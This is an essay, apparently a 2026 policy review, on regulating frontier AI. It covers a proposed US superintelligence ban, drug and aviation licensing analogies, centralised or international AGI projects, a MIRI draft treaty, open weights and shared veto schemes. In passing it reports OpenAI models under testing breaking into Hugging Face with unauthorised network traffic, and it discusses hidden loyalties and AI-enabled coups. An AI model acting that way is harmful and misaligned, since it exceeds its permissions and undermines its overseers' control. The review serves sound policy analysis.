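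The ban also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which extends it well beyond hypothetical machines. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's examples are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even internally.

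An AI agent built to automate alignment research might propose a training method meant to make models less deceptive, write the code, train and test some small models, and try again. This is AI research and development in the ordinary sense. The listed trait depends on what a system can do, so the agent would have it even if its purpose were safety, and the same skills would let it work on making models more capable. Under the quoted wording, the agent would almost certainly be illegal, and a charity that paid for it could be breaking the law too.

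A lawyer could argue that the agent automates only part of "the process". That argument might protect a narrow tool, such as a program that flags suspicious answers for a human to read, but it is weak for an agent that runs the whole cycle of experiments. Banning the trait concerning deception creates a separate problem, because alignment researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive so that they can check whether their tests catch it.

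An exemption for safety research could change these answers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the bill's text, does not mention one, and neither does Roll Call's account. The summary does have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and somebody has to possess a model to remove anything from it. Without an express exemption, researchers would depend on the agency's goodwill.

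The summary sets a maximum prison sentence of 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for organisations. The sponsors compare the prison sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher who suspected that an agent could automate AI research, and continued anyway, might therefore be guilty without intending to build a banned system.

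His main objection is that the bill punishes systems for what they might lead to, and that it would outlaw the leading models already in use. The sponsors' own press release supports this objection, since it states that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". So does Cotra (2026), who in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* interprets METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that AI has already pushed the company past its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's models would probably meet even the stricter half of the definition, "greatly accelerate". The approval process would then be of little use for frontier models, because a model with a forbidden trait cannot be licensed, however much evidence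 there is that it is safe.

The sponsors might not regard this as a mistake. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build more advanced products is irresponsible. Casar told reporters that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", and stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports endorsements from current AI company employees, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems. Someone who wants to stop AI from building its successors also has a reason to refuse an exemption for alignment, since any laboratory could call its research agent a safety project. Human researchers could carry on without such agents. Whether the ban makes the world safer depends on whether it slows capability research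 more than alignment research, and neither side has a good way to measure this.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti notes, although Democrats take over in January. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), then told an NPR podcast that a "skinny bill" on that subject alone might win some Republican support. When asked how it would work, he referred back to S. 5493, which uses the term once and never defines it, as Schlangen notes.

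A shorter bill would need its own definition. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI systems, and says people often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full automation with no human intervention. A ban on only full automation would leave the alignment agent legal as long as people directed its work. A company could also evade the ban easily by having an employee approve each step without reading it. The SAFE AI Act is meant to address this by letting officials set the level of "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast capabilities grow. A milder bill from the office of Rep. Whitesides and others, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the government track the trend. That would produce better evidence for a later ban, but would mean waiting for that evidence.

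### Drugs, aircraft and AI models

Casar's appeal to other industries is most persuasive for medicines. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, and manufacturers have since had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new rules had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, and patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than those injured by a bad one.

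Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, doubts that its methods would transfer easily to AI. He and Carson Ezell explain why in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A drug is a particular substance for a stated use, whereas developers keep changing a model and customers attach it to new tools, so it is hard to say what a regulator has approved. Drug trials can also measure how often a known side effect occurs, but nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms from AI, or even everything that could go wrong. Those harms can spread to people who never used the product, and responsibility is divided among the company that trains a model, others that adapt it, and the people who use it.

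Defenders of licensing have a reasonable answer to the objection that AI products keep changing. Drug companies already need approval for important changes, and an authority could require the same of AI developers or license the company as a whole. Defenders can also answer the objection that responsibility is scattered, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and the authority could concentrate on them. Uncertainty about safety is harder to answer, because it gives the public a reason to make developers prove safety but leaves officials unsure what would count as proof. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI, but they expect regulators to learn from lighter regulation and better tests first, which is sensible if there is time.

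The comparison with the FDA is weakest on how far harm can spread. The FDA limits danger by having trials start with a small number of volunteers, but even a small test of an AI system can have large effects. OpenAI's models were under internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face. An authority that waited for test results before getting involved would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

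Aviation is a better model in one respect, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses both products and organisations, as a combined AI regime would. It approves the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it and each aircraft built, while airlines and pilots need certificates of their own. Unlike an AI regulator, though, the FAA has engineers who can calculate failure rates for parts whose physics they understand, and who have learned from a century of crashes. Even so, it delegated much of its review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American ban lasted 20 months. They could enforce this because they knew where every aircraft was, but a regulator would not know where every copy of a model's weights was once people had downloaded them.

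Comparisons with the FDA usually leave out its rule for research. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must submit its plans, and it may generally start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it must wait for the agency's approval. An AI authority could likewise have a short deadline to object to a contained alignment experiment, but require full approval before release. The alignment agent would then be reviewed, which S. 5493 as quoted would not provide for.

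## The case for one central project or an international authority

A national licensing agency would regulate companies that still compete with one another, and it would have no power over developers abroad. Some writers therefore want to move the most dangerous work into one project or put every country's developers under one international authority.

Much of the supporters' case is that a sole developer could stop to test a model without giving rivals time to overtake it, which competing companies can't do. A single decision-maker would also avoid the unilateralist's curse, because a more optimistic group couldn't go ahead with research it had refused to allow.

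Centralisation would also put dangerous work in fewer places, which a government could guard. Belfield (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024) wrote that no AI company yet had security that could stop organised criminals, let alone a hostile state. He added that companies, unlike governments, don't have to take into account the risks they impose on everyone else. A government may still consider only the risks to its own citizens, which is one reason to prefer an international body.

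These benefits are uncertain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task) into one project. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the US lead over China, which could give the project room to slow down later. But China might pool its own resources in response, and pausing would be politically hard for a project founded to beat China. Thieves would have only one target, but more reason to attack it. Hadshar and Davidson expect less racing among Western developers, though perhaps not much less, and think the race with China could either ease or intensify.

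### Four designs

In a national project, one government decides which alignment research may proceed. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. She notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to buy so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether this would work.

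An allied public-private partnership would share the decision among several democracies and the participating companies. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which America's allies paid part of the cost and received benefits according to their contribution. He ranks the partnership above both private and national projects for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, below a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and they depend on the allies having real votes, because a partnership that the United States could overrule would be a national project with foreign investors.

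An international laboratory could instead have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, so they would decide which research could proceed, and their method of voting would matter a great deal. Forethought has discussed a more commercial model based on Intelsat, the consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, in which votes were weighted by each member's investment.

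Belfield's version of an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would write safety standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help spread AI's benefits, without building AI itself. National regulators would still decide whether a particular training run could start, but a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's rules. Countries and companies would still compete to develop AI under common standards. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and he concedes that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the agency.

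Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has so much military value and the risk of espionage is so high. But MIRI, an alignment nonprofit, would put the two governments jointly in charge of stopping frontier AI development.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty in fifteen articles. Each member country would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on its territory. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft sets limits on computation.

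| Operations used in a new training run | What the draft requires | A past example of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval | The reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only approved techniques | GPT-3, about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | A ban, with possible exceptions | DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

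The ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> at which Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulation might begin. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could keep running those models, but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

Limits like these wouldn't last if researchers kept finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which needs no approval, would match one of today's 10<sup>24</sup> runs in a little over four years (3<sup>4.2</sup> is about 100). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself brought savings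 equal to about two years of progress.

The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs, on training methods that would let people avoid the monitored sites, and on improvements to AI chips and chip manufacturing. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as the work did not advance AI's general abilities.

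A new Coalition Technical Body would administer all this. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if officials could review it. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish "prohibited" research. The division could redraw both boundaries as the science changed, and researchers could ask it for a ruling or a revision. In an emergency, the body's director-general could move a boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto any decision of the technical body.

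Giving two governments a veto over training runs makes them less likely to approve a dangerous run but more likely to block a safe one. If American and Chinese inspectors each had a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a run, independently of each other, both would approve a dangerous run 0.25 per cent of the time, and at least one would block a safe run 9.75 per cent of the time. In practice they might block many more safe runs, because either government could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

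Joint approval is also harder to arrange than a ban. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that countries may have to share algorithms and other secrets before they can jointly judge whether a new system is safe. A ban requires less sharing. But if it can't hold for long, the participating countries will soon have to decide what to approve.

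### Checking chips and people

Inspectors can find chips more easily than they can find research. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, member countries would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors could watch the facilities with cameras, measure their electricity use, and rerun declared jobs to check that owners had described them truthfully. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. A cluster just under the size limit would need about two years to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

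To check on research, American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who used to do restricted work, track where they work now, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and could claim asylum abroad. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher and colleagues (2025) think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, although some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. They also acknowledge that verifiers would find it particularly hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

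Mistakes in enforcement could do serious harm, because members could respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes, even against a country that had never joined. The Executive Council would review each use of force, but possibly only afterward.

AI progress has also made one of the draft's assumptions outdated. The draft lets people keep running existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate a large part of AI research, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them. By late 2026 Anthropic was close to its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, or already past it. An agreement signed now would need to include close monitoring of model use, which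 Scher and colleagues describe as more invasive and perhaps impossible to do reliably.

### The alignment research that would stay legal

No article exempts alignment research by name. Researchers could test existing models, study their internal workings and train small ones without permission, as long as the work did not advance general abilities or weaken verification. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, including some larger than the general ban allows. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. The 80-processor cluster that the Center for AI Safety lends to researchers would almost certainly need monitoring.

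Researchers who invent new training methods would have the most trouble. The reinforcement learning that produced InstructGPT was too small a training run to need approval, but the research behind it might still have been illegal, because an official could reasonably see InstructGPT's advantage over the far larger GPT-3 as a dramatic saving in computation. Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations could use only techniques on the technical body's approved list, and inspectors would treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research. A researcher with a promising way to make models more honest would have to get it onto the list before testing it at scale.

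S. 5493 would almost certainly outlaw the AI agent for alignment research, but this draft is somewhat more permissive. A laboratory could run such an agent on an existing model, as long as the agent did no restricted research. Training a better agent would be harder, because officials could examine the training data for signs that the developer was teaching the model to automate AI research.

Scher and colleagues would rather not depend on AI agents for alignment research, because the agents may prove too weak to solve alignment or too untrustworthy to use. They would instead prepare for a halt lasting decades. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research essential because human researchers are too scarce and too slow. If he is right, restricting these agents could greatly lengthen the halt that the draft is meant to make productive.

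### Making research secret

The MIRI draft would prohibit some research, whereas research classification would allow it but make certain findings official secrets. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a scheme in which Congress would authorise government agencies to classify AI research done in universities and companies. Anyone who published a classified finding before the government declassified it would face penalties like those for revealing other official secrets. The aim is to keep dangerous methods from criminals and foreign rivals. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Mark and Scher call classification a sound policy but expect it to face a demanding test under the First Amendment.

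Suppose a doctoral student finds a cheap way to make small models much better at planning. If the law classified whole categories of findings, the discovery would be secret before any official had read it. The student would have to report it and leave it out of a public thesis, and might need a security clearance to continue. A supervisor without clearance could lose access to the student's work. If officials instead classified findings one by one, universities would probably have to submit papers for review so that officials would know about the findings.

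A company could keep using a classified method in its own products while its competitors were forbidden to learn it, which might give the company a commercial advantage. Alignment researchers with security clearance would benefit from seeing results too dangerous to publish, while those without clearance would be studying outdated methods without knowing it.

### If the only decider is wrong

A single decider may make fewer harmful choices than ten independent ones, but it has no rival to expose its mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to build disagreement into the project. Technical staff would report to its leaders at regular intervals, after every set increase in "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. At each checkpoint, work would stop until the team had made a safety case. Congress would give a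 board of technical experts the power to refuse a training run, and a team not involved in managing the risks would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Employees could file formal dissents anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve them.

These rules would have given Coxon and Robinson somewhere to take their concerns before they resigned, and would also help against a manager who ignored bad news. They offer less protection against an error that the whole project shares, since the board, the monitors and the engineers would study the same test results and probably come from the same few companies. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each approach to alignment its own team, which would preserve some variety, but the same leaders would decide which teams received computing power.

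Secrecy makes shared errors harder to find. Anthropic learned of weaknesses in its internal monitoring because it let METR look for them. In a classified project, an outsider would need clearance to look and permission to publish. Hadshar and Davidson add that a monopoly removes competitors with the skill and motive to expose bad practice. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, which helps when an employee already knows that something is wrong but doesn't bring in outside scientists who would spot flaws that insiders missed.

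The MIRI draft answers this objection better, though only for governments. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it collected, and each would run its own checks. Two governments that distrust each other are likely to examine the evidence more critically than a project's own auditors. Independent scientists would see much less, because the body would keep the detailed results of its model tests secret unless the director-general decided that releasing them might reduce the risk of extinction.

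### Control of the project as political power

Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and many coups have failed because too few of them did. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's jobs. They warned that leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally, that developers could train hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, and that a small group could keep for itself the systems that are best at planning, hacking and weapons design.

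A single project would make all of this easier. No competitor would have a similar model, and few independent experts would be able to detect a hidden loyalty. The project would also work closely with the government that controlled the army. Even without a coup, the rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI, since no competitors would push the project to sell its best systems. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government.

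Hadshar and Davidson consider several safeguards. The project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Laws could bar it from lobbying or investing in media companies and require it to publish its risk assessments. These measures would spread access and make abuses more visible. But the project would share its models only because of a policy its leaders could drop, whereas a company would lose customers if it stopped sharing its products. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its limits once it became powerful enough.

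A partnership between countries would be harder for one leader to capture, especially if limits were built into the hardware. Belfield describes chips that would not begin a frontier training run until every partner had approved it cryptographically. This would stop one government from secretly training a model with a hidden loyalty. The technology still needs development, and it would not by itself stop whoever held a finished model from misusing it.

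Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement carries less risk of dictatorship than the current race, which could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Officials would not build superintelligence under the agreement, so they would have none to use against anyone. They could still track scientists' careers and shut down data centres, and countries that did not join could not buy AI chips freely. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations.

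How much of this risk to accept depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without central control. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, so it supports research bans that it says are normally a bad idea. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and conclude, with little confidence, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. They also suggest a compromise in which several companies keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The companies could then expose one another's mistakes, but the central body could still misjudge what it approved.

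## The case against any single gatekeeper

Even the compromise that Hadshar and Davidson suggest would leave the final decision to one body. Some critics want research and models to be open by default, with laws against harmful uses and no gatekeeper. Others accept that somebody must sometimes refuse permission, but want several independent bodies to share that power so that none decides alone.

If developers let anyone download their models, much alignment research, such as testing a new safeguard, would no longer need permission from the developer or an official.

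### What a licence could stop, and for how long

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expected malicious developers to ignore the rule. A government would then have to find unlicensed training runs, perhaps by making data centres report customers who use large amounts of computing power. But training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training a program to recognise images at a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold. As costs fall, governments have to monitor ever smaller customers and cooperate across borders to do it.

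One example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 processors for 60 days, and Amazon rented these processors for $1.44 to $4.10 an hour each.

384 processors × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 processor-hours

That comes to about $0.8 million at the lower price and about $2.3 million at the higher. Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost below $1 million, noting that bulk buyers generally pay less than the hourly rate. Many organisations could afford even $2.3 million.

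But Falcon was much weaker than GPT-4, and it was far too small to need the kind of licence Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so the whole cluster could have done at most about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 60 days. Their suggested threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about 160 times higher. At the same rental prices, a run of that size would have cost at least $130 million.

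Frontier AI development has since become much more expensive. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The final run is also a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

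The cost example therefore fails as an argument about the frontier, where few organisations can pay and a government could easily find them. It is more convincing for abilities that the leaders reached some time ago, because latecomers can learn from them which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research computing in a year, about 3 per cent of OpenAI's total, though Denain and Wu caution that data from three companies can't establish how much latecomers save. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer released the weights, came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

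A licensing authority would also have trouble maintaining its threshold. Epoch AI projects that a fixed limit on training computation would cover more and more models. The authority would have to process them all or keep raising the limit, and each increase would exempt models with abilities it had previously controlled.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years". That still looks right, though the delay could be shorter. The argument from cost is therefore a good argument against a permanent system of control but not against a delay, because a few years are worth having if people use them well. Amodei thinks that even one or two could greatly reduce the risk.

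### Who keeps the full model

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that licensing would be more dangerous if it worked than if it failed. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of them will never be used for harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot.

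The developer's staff would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead would grow. Everyone else who wanted power would have a reason to steal the weights, or to take over the company or government department that controlled them. The licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology, which Howard thinks might make it the most powerful group in the world.

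He applies this mainly to the future that supporters of licensing fear, in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful and unequal access to it becomes dangerous too. If AI turns out to be useful but ordinary, he expects licensing to do limited damage. Narayanan and Kapoor add problems that arise even with ordinary AI. When thousands of products rely on one model, a single security flaw exposes them all, and a job applicant whom the model misjudges may be rejected by every employer that uses it.

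Howard would regulate how people use AI. Anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, some connections would need safety checks first, and governments would secure equipment such as machines that print DNA. He reasons that developing a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face break-in makes this hard to defend, because OpenAI was only testing the models involved. Howard could reply that testing counts as use, but then his rules would have to cover experiments inside laboratories, and somebody would have to decide which experiments could go ahead.

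### Openness in 2026

Many companies publicly supported open weights in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared and the Trump administration considered restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies backing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's letter had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training their own, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Their position is milder than Howard's. They ask governments not to restrict open models prematurely, and signing does not commit a company to releasing its own best model.

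In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further in *The Future is for Everyone*. He wants to distribute superintelligence widely because he thinks no single system could be benevolent to everyone when people's values conflict. He expects safety to come from a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use theirs to find and repair flaws.

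Much of this distribution would happen through Meta's own services. Zuckerberg promises to release "some" open-source models, and Meta's board will approve the safety criteria and check each release against them. People who use a Meta agent without having its weights depend on the company in much the way Howard warned about.

Zuckerberg also describes how the balance could fail. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and so could outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that the leading laboratories and cloud companies devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. This limit would be voluntary, and a company that broke it could gain a great deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which wants a pause, asking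 why Meta thinks "they — or anyone" could control something so much smarter.

### Nobody can recall an open release

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after an open release can publish a corrected version, but it can't withdraw the copies that people already have. Amodei made this point in July on Anthropic's website, and the open letter concedes that developers can't control weights they have released.

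The two possible mistakes are therefore unequal. A company that wrongly holds back a safe model for a month loses a month of benefits and can then release it, but it can't take back a dangerous model it wrongly released. Howard answers that restrictions may also be impossible to undo, because whoever gains power from exclusive access will resist giving it up. That could happen, but it would take time and many further decisions, while a popular download becomes impossible to recall within hours. This difference is a good reason to delay releasing a model that might have catastrophic abilities, but a poor reason to delay weaker models.

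Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and opposes a ban. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that AI could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if governments hurried.

Scott Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but he would not ban them now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that criminals will cause a limited disaster first and that governments will then act quickly. He admits that AI might improve too fast for a small warning attack to happen first. He also doesn't address the problem that a ban passed after such an attack would not retrieve the models people had already downloaded.

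### Dividing the power to refuse

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate oversight. One alternative is polycentric governance, in which several partly independent bodies each control something different and monitor one another. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) applies this idea to frontier AI.

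One proposal would put a supervisor inside each laboratory. The supervisor could stop certain actions, whereas the evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit can only look and publish. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that none could punish its own supervisor by withholding money. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts with universities and aims to prevent the military and abusive use of AI research. It argues that ethics statements fail because the people who write them have no power to refuse anything. It proposes vetoes over the transfer and deployment of research, triggered by criteria set in advance, such as a credible risk of military use or a breach of international law. People whom the technology might harm would have binding votes.

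| Body | What it could do | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor inside a laboratory | Stop large training runs, releases of very capable models, or agents leaving a test environment | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Legislatures and government buyers | Attach conditions to budgets and purchases | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Investors | Vote against management or withhold money | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
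| Hospitals, banks and other users | Refuse to buy a system, or overrule its decisions | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Universities | Refuse a transfer or partnership through a veto committee | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Research funders | Make grants depend on enforceable safeguards | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Conferences and repositories | Require disclosure and enforce conditions of use | Sahoo and colleagues |

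Sahoo and colleagues support their case with a simple model in which responsibility is spread over *n* actors and each link between them holds with probability α. They take the enforceable share of responsibility to be α<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, which is about 13 per cent with their default values of six actors and a 95 per cent probability. They assume that a binding veto raises this share to 100 per cent, so the model clarifies their reasoning but does not provide evidence that vetoes work.

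### When the bodies disagree

Many disagreements between bodies would need no ruling, because each body controls something different. A funder that refuses a grant withholds only its own money, so the researchers can look for another funder. This protects good research from one mistaken refusal, but it also gives dangerous research a way to continue. A supervisor's order to stop is stronger because it blocks the action itself. Giving several bodies this veto over the same action would block more safe work, as the example of the ten reviewers showed.

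Rosenbacke and colleagues set out how a dispute with a supervisor would proceed. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The company could appeal quickly, and anyone who overrode a warning would have to give their name and reason, and both would be published.

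The independent body would have the final say on the most dangerous decisions, which makes it close to a single gatekeeper. Its power would be narrower than a licensor's, because work could continue until somebody objected. Nobody has founded such a body. The scheme would begin as a contract, and a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. For that reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues expect lasting oversight to need laws, including licensing. Dividing power may therefore limit what a licensor can do but still leave a need for one.

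Supervisors also have to notice problems and be willing to act. Swiss regulators had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but never used their strongest power before it collapsed in 2023. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, so that outsiders can see when checking falls behind. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in the idea.

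They have no equivalent for open models. Once the weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside.

### A finding that helps attackers and defenders equally

Suppose a university team studying safeguards discovers a cheap way to find weaknesses in any language model. Developers could use it to repair their models, but so could criminals who want to break them. Both groups would need three days to start using the method, and developers would then need another fourteen days to repair a model that runs on their own computers.

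If the team publishes at once, attackers can strike from day 3 but the repairs don't arrive until day 17, which leaves systems exposed for two weeks. Copies of open models stay vulnerable until their owners replace them, and some owners never will. However, other researchers might find a faster repair, and nobody has to choose who deserves a warning.

Supporters of openness can cite a case in which defenders needed unrestricted tools. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, they sent the attacker's commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model themselves also kept stolen credentials off other companies' computers. In its *Security incident disclosure*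 (2026), Hugging Face adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from open models, but it involved reconstructing an attack, and preventing one may be harder.

Under Sahoo and colleagues' proposal, a university committee could stop the team from giving working software to a surveillance company but not from publishing the paper, because the veto excludes inquiry and publication. The method takes so few resources that the paper gives attackers nearly everything they need.

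A temporary hold, modelled on the supervisor's emergency stop, would work better. The team would tell developers immediately and publish on day 17 unless an independent body extended the delay. If the university wanted to wait and a conference wanted to publish, the university's decision would stand until the hold expired, and the conference's would stand after that. Attackers would lose their two weeks if nobody leaked or rediscovered the method. But somebody would have to decide which developers to warn, and a small company left off the list would learn of the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

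The result depends heavily on how long repairs take. If defenders needed three years, as they might against a new virus, immediate publication would give attackers three years to use the finding. A hold would also have to last three years, so the independent body would have to renew it about 60 times or make the finding secret.

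## Which alignment research can do harm, and can it be recognised in advance?

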